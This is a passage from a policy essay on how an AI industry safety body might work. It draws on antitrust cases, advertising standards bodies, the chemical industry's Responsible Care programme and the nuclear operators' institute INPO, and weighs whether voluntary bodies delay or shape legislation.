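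*Agreed delays* are much riskier, because a promise to hold back a product looks like a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

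| Version of the scheme | Who decides on a pause | Legal risk | Weakness as a safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that each developer hires separately | Medium, because one company's failed test stops another's work | Developers can end their contracts |
| Formal agreement | All the developers, through promises to one another | High, possibly illegal per se | Hard to verify, especially abroad |

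Features that make an agreement to pause dependable, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. That's plausible, but few company lawyers would want to be the first to rely on this argument in court.

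A law requiring developers to stop at a given danger level would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Government supervision can also protect a body, as the SEC's control over FINRA's rules does. American law has no general equivalent of Australian authorisation.

*Refusing to deal with outsiders* is the kind of cooperation most likely to end in court, because the loss falls on one company with the motive and money to sue, whereas an agreed delay spreads a small loss over millions of customers. An AI body would also lack the Alliance's best defence. Judge Boyle noted that X had not accused the advertisers of trying to help one of its rivals. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI persuaded cloud companies to drop a competitor's model, the competitor would accuse them of trying to help themselves.

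Fair procedure would help an AI safety body defend its sanctions under competition law. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private wires to a Texas dealer without telling him why or hearing his side. An AI safety body could give a developer time to reply to its test results and a right of appeal. If it then let each cloud company decide for itself whether to keep hosting the model, the sanction would be weaker, but the developer would find it much harder to prove a boycott.

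## How far the comparison between advertising and AI holds

American judges apply the same competition law to dress designers, boiler makers and AI companies, so the legal lessons from older industries carry over fairly directly. Lessons about what makes a company obey its industry's rules carry over less well, because an AI safety body would have far fewer members than an advertising body and would be trying to prevent much worse harms.

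### Where AI differs from advertising

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free-riding among the main challenges to self-regulation. The problem is weaker when there are few companies. Suppose a law would cost each AI developer $1 billion a year, and one developer's carelessness would raise the chance of that law by ten percentage points. The carelessness would give that developer an expected loss of $100 million a year. If a shampoo maker faces a law that would cost it £10 million, and its conduct changes the chance of that law by a hundredth of a percentage point, its expected loss is £1,000. Having few companies therefore gives each AI developer a stronger reason to comply, but it also weakens the safety body, which depends on those companies for funding and can hardly expel any of them.

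The difference in the severity of harm mostly weakens the comparison. If a false claim about shampoo runs for two months before a ruling, buyers lose a few pounds each. Thomas argues that some harms from AI would be irreversible and impossible to compensate, so the rules have to work before release. A compliance rate that is acceptable in advertising may therefore be too low for AI. If companies release 50 frontier models a year and follow the rules for 96% of them, two models a year break the rules. If each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the industry can expect one disaster about every fifty years. Australian television and alcohol companies do have advertisements checked in advance, but reading a script takes much less time than testing a model.

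Outsiders also see much less of what AI companies do than of what advertisers do, so an AI body could not rely on complaints from the public. It would need inspectors with access to company records, and members would have to agree to give them that access.

The rapid change in AI is the best argument for an industry body. Advertising's rule against misleading claims has needed little change since the international code of 1937, but Thomas expects that a framework designed for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for the company's next major model, GPT-4. An industry body can replace an outdated test faster than a legislature can, although frequent updating opens it to the influence Khan warned about.

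Competition across borders also weakens the comparison. A foreign soap maker that wants British customers has to advertise in Britain, where the Advertising Standards Authority can deal with it. AI developers sell the same model in many countries and compete with companies that no national body can reach. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reports, but that is still far from a common rule. Buyers in one country can refuse an uncertified foreign model, but that won't stop a criminal from downloading it.

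### The bodies that lasted

Failed bodies are easier to study than surviving ones because a collapse produces court rulings and angry final reports, while a survivor quietly goes on handling complaints. But looking mainly at failures can mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 advertising bodies once existed and four failed, including three that depended on a single sponsor. If 18 of the 36 survivors also had a single sponsor, then 86% of single-sponsor bodies survived, compared with 95% of the others. Single-sponsor bodies would have failed nearly three times as often, but most would still have survived. A feature common among failures may therefore not have caused them.

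Some features that people credit for the survivors' success were also present in the failures. Australia's first council had public members, media refusal and a national law against misleading advertising, and it still closed. Two other features better explain why the British and American bodies have lasted. Companies or officials kept finding new uses for them. Ofcom gave the British Authority its broadcasting work, and American companies used the National Advertising Division against their rivals. Both bodies could also replace lost support. The British industry introduced a levy when one trade association's money was no longer enough, and the American system outlived the political pressure that created it. The Australian council found no replacement when media owners withdrew.

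The business scholar Andrew King gives a similar list, drawn from several industries, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* He says effective programmes draw on pressure from government or campaigners, check compliance clearly and impartially, and have a forum where members can change the rules. The British system has all three.

The advertising failures were often temporary. South Africa had a new body within about a month of the old one's liquidation, and Australia had one within fifteen months of the old council's last complaint. The American broadcasters' code and the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which both ended after competition lawsuits, never returned. These are very few cases, but they suggest that a lawsuit is a greater threat to an American AI body than a year of low income.

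Advertising bodies may also have lasted because governments took over the most dangerous subjects, leaving the bodies with complaints where a mistake does limited harm. Britain, for example, banned cigarette advertising on television by law in 1965. Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, argues that associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. Frontier AI is now such an industry, as chemicals was in the 1980s.

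### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. The share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

Canadian companies started the Responsible Care programme in 1985, and the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but not by any set amount. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year. By 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. A member of its board described the approach as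 a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks leave each developer about as much discretion.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. American factories have to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, so the researchers could follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much pollution a plant with a given number of workers would normally release, and gave plants that released more a worse score.

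Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began. They were also larger and better known, so they had the most to gain from a better reputation. They then improved more slowly than non-members. Across the industry, toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the decade, but the decline sped up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

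The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. That test relies mainly on data from the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more fully, which would make them appear to pollute more.

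Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants between 1988 and 2001. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second method gave a cut less than a quarter as large. The larger estimate relies on the debatable assumption that pressure from pollution regulators made companies join but did not itself make their plants safer.

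An explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours, so members may have used the programme mainly for measures that also benefited them. If so, an AI safety body without penalties would help most with dangers that also hurt the developer, such as the theft of model weights, and least when a model helps its users harm strangers.

The programme did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after Responsible Care began. Investors may have noticed that plants were becoming safer, or the shared label may have made careless companies harder to spot, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen".

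The chemical industry's association hoped that outside checks would make its self-regulation work, and it made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared member and non-member plants among 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Both results give reason to doubt that the auditors in the AI accord of September 2026 will be effective, because the chemical industry's certifiers, like those auditors, examined each company's own management systems.

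### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO has no legal authority, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses the plants and enforces the law.

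INPO describes its methods in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). A team visits each plant about every two years. A full review takes 18 to 25 specialists, many of them from other utilities, who watch the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies and examine areas from maintenance to fire protection. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and reports the findings to the utility's chief executive in person. Plants also have to report operating problems, the most urgent within six working days. INPO bases recommendations on the worst of these, and every member must follow them.

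James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its success to the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, support from the industry, accountability and independence. Three other explanations are easier to check:

- *Peers do the inspecting.* An engineer who runs a similar reactor is hard to fool, and takes good ideas home afterwards.
- *Insurance costs more for badly rated plants.* Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance, so a utility can't avoid this penalty by going without cover.
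- *The NRC can close a plant.* King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the agency its own assessment of a member, and that one of those cases ended in an order to shut down.

Peer pressure has sometimes needed the regulator's help. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives left within months. Some members also challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

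INPO also succeeded because the utilities had little to gain from cheating one another. For its first two decades, most of them sold electricity at prices set by state regulators, in areas where they had no rivals, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers. But each could lose everything through another's accident, because the public might turn against all reactors. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for oil companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* summarises the obstacles the commission listed. Only 26 utilities ran reactors, on 66 sites, and their technology was fairly uniform. Oil companies were more numerous and more varied, and their executives worried about revealing proprietary techniques. AI companies are few, like the utilities, but they guard their techniques at least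 as closely as oil companies do.

It is unclear how much INPO contributed to the improvement in nuclear safety. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained experience. Because every utility joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. Much of the praise for INPO also comes from people who have worked for it or with it.

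The next few years may provide a better test. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others say it is too early to commit. If they build plants and still don't join, researchers will at last have a comparison group.

### Which advertising lessons hold up

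| Lesson from advertising | Responsible Care | Nuclear operators' institute |
|---|---|---|
| Companies obey when disobedience costs them something | Confirms it for pollution, less clearly for accidents | Confirms it, through insurance and the regulator |
| A public authority should stand behind the industry body | Fits, since the programme had no such link | Confirms it |
| Publicity disciplines companies | Barely tested, since companies graded themselves | Contradicts it, since the ratings are confidential |
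| Independent outsiders make better judges | Certification had no measurable effect | Contradicts it in part, since peers do most of the inspecting |
| A few large payers put a body at risk | Not tested | Contradicts it, since a few dozen utilities have paid since 1979 |

The lesson about relying on a few large payers probably doesn't apply to the nuclear industry, because a utility that stopped paying would face higher insurance premiums and a suspicious regulator. An AI body backed by similar pressure from insurers and regulators could operate with three or six large payers. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has neither kind of pressure behind it so far.

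Confidentiality encourages utilities to be open with inspectors, but it leaves the public less informed. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC had not issued a public warning because INPO had already alerted the operators. GAO told the agency to publish its warnings anyway. An AI safety body could encourage openness and still inform the public by keeping its inspection reports private and publishing a short notice of any flaw that might affect other models.

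Peer inspection is harder to copy, because it would require AI companies to show unreleased models to competitors. A safety body would have to employ its own inspectors, perhaps people who had left the laboratories and agreed not to return for a few years. It would have to keep replacing them as their knowledge went out of date.

### Whether voluntary bodies prepare the way for law or delay it

Even a weak voluntary body can lay the groundwork for laws by writing technical standards, which lawmakers rarely know how to do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which lost the Hydrolevel case, published its first boiler code in the 1910s, and most US states have since made the code compulsory. The European Union's AI Act leaves many technical details to private standards bodies. Thomas notes that their members come mostly from industry.

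The opposite view is that an industry uses its own standards to argue against a law. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes a clear example. From the early 2000s the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, opposed a federal rule that would have required every offshore operator to have a complete safety management system, and favoured voluntary recommended practices instead. Many of the same companies already worked under such a rule in the North Sea, where Britain had introduced one after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The American government announced its rule in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven workers.

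The new rule made the trade association's recommended practice compulsory. The voluntary standard had therefore helped delay the law and then supplied much of its content.

Training for nuclear plant staff has a similar history. In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set training requirements. The agency relied instead on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that was already accrediting the utilities' courses. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC issued them in 1993, and utilities can meet them through the same accreditation, which an independent board now decides. The voluntary scheme gave the agency a workable standard, but that standard became binding only after the lawsuit.

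A voluntary programme can also weaken the enforcement of existing law. Responsible Care members have had fewer planned inspections from federal workplace-safety officials than comparable plants. In 1982 the NRC cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work, although by 1991 the congressional auditors had found no sign that the NRC was substituting INPO's work for its own inspections. The NRC now plans to inspect plants less, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture, according to Camacho.

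Whether a weak body does more good than harm depends on how long it delays the law. Suppose a law would arrive in three years and cut a danger by 60%, while a voluntary body can start at once but cuts it by only 20%. If the body delays the law by one year, it cuts the danger by 20% for four years, which is better than the 60% cut the law would have made in the fourth year alone. The two are equal at a delay of a year and a half, and with a longer delay the body does more harm than good. A body that makes the eventual law better can justify a longer delay, but if the danger is growing quickly, even a short one may be too much.

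In California, at least, the voluntary stage for AI was short. Sixteen months after companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, the state required large developers by law to do so, though each company still decides what its framework requires. Members of an AI safety body could help fix this by agreeing on common tests, worded so that a legislature could adopt them, and by promising not to cite the body's existence as a reason to vote against a bill.
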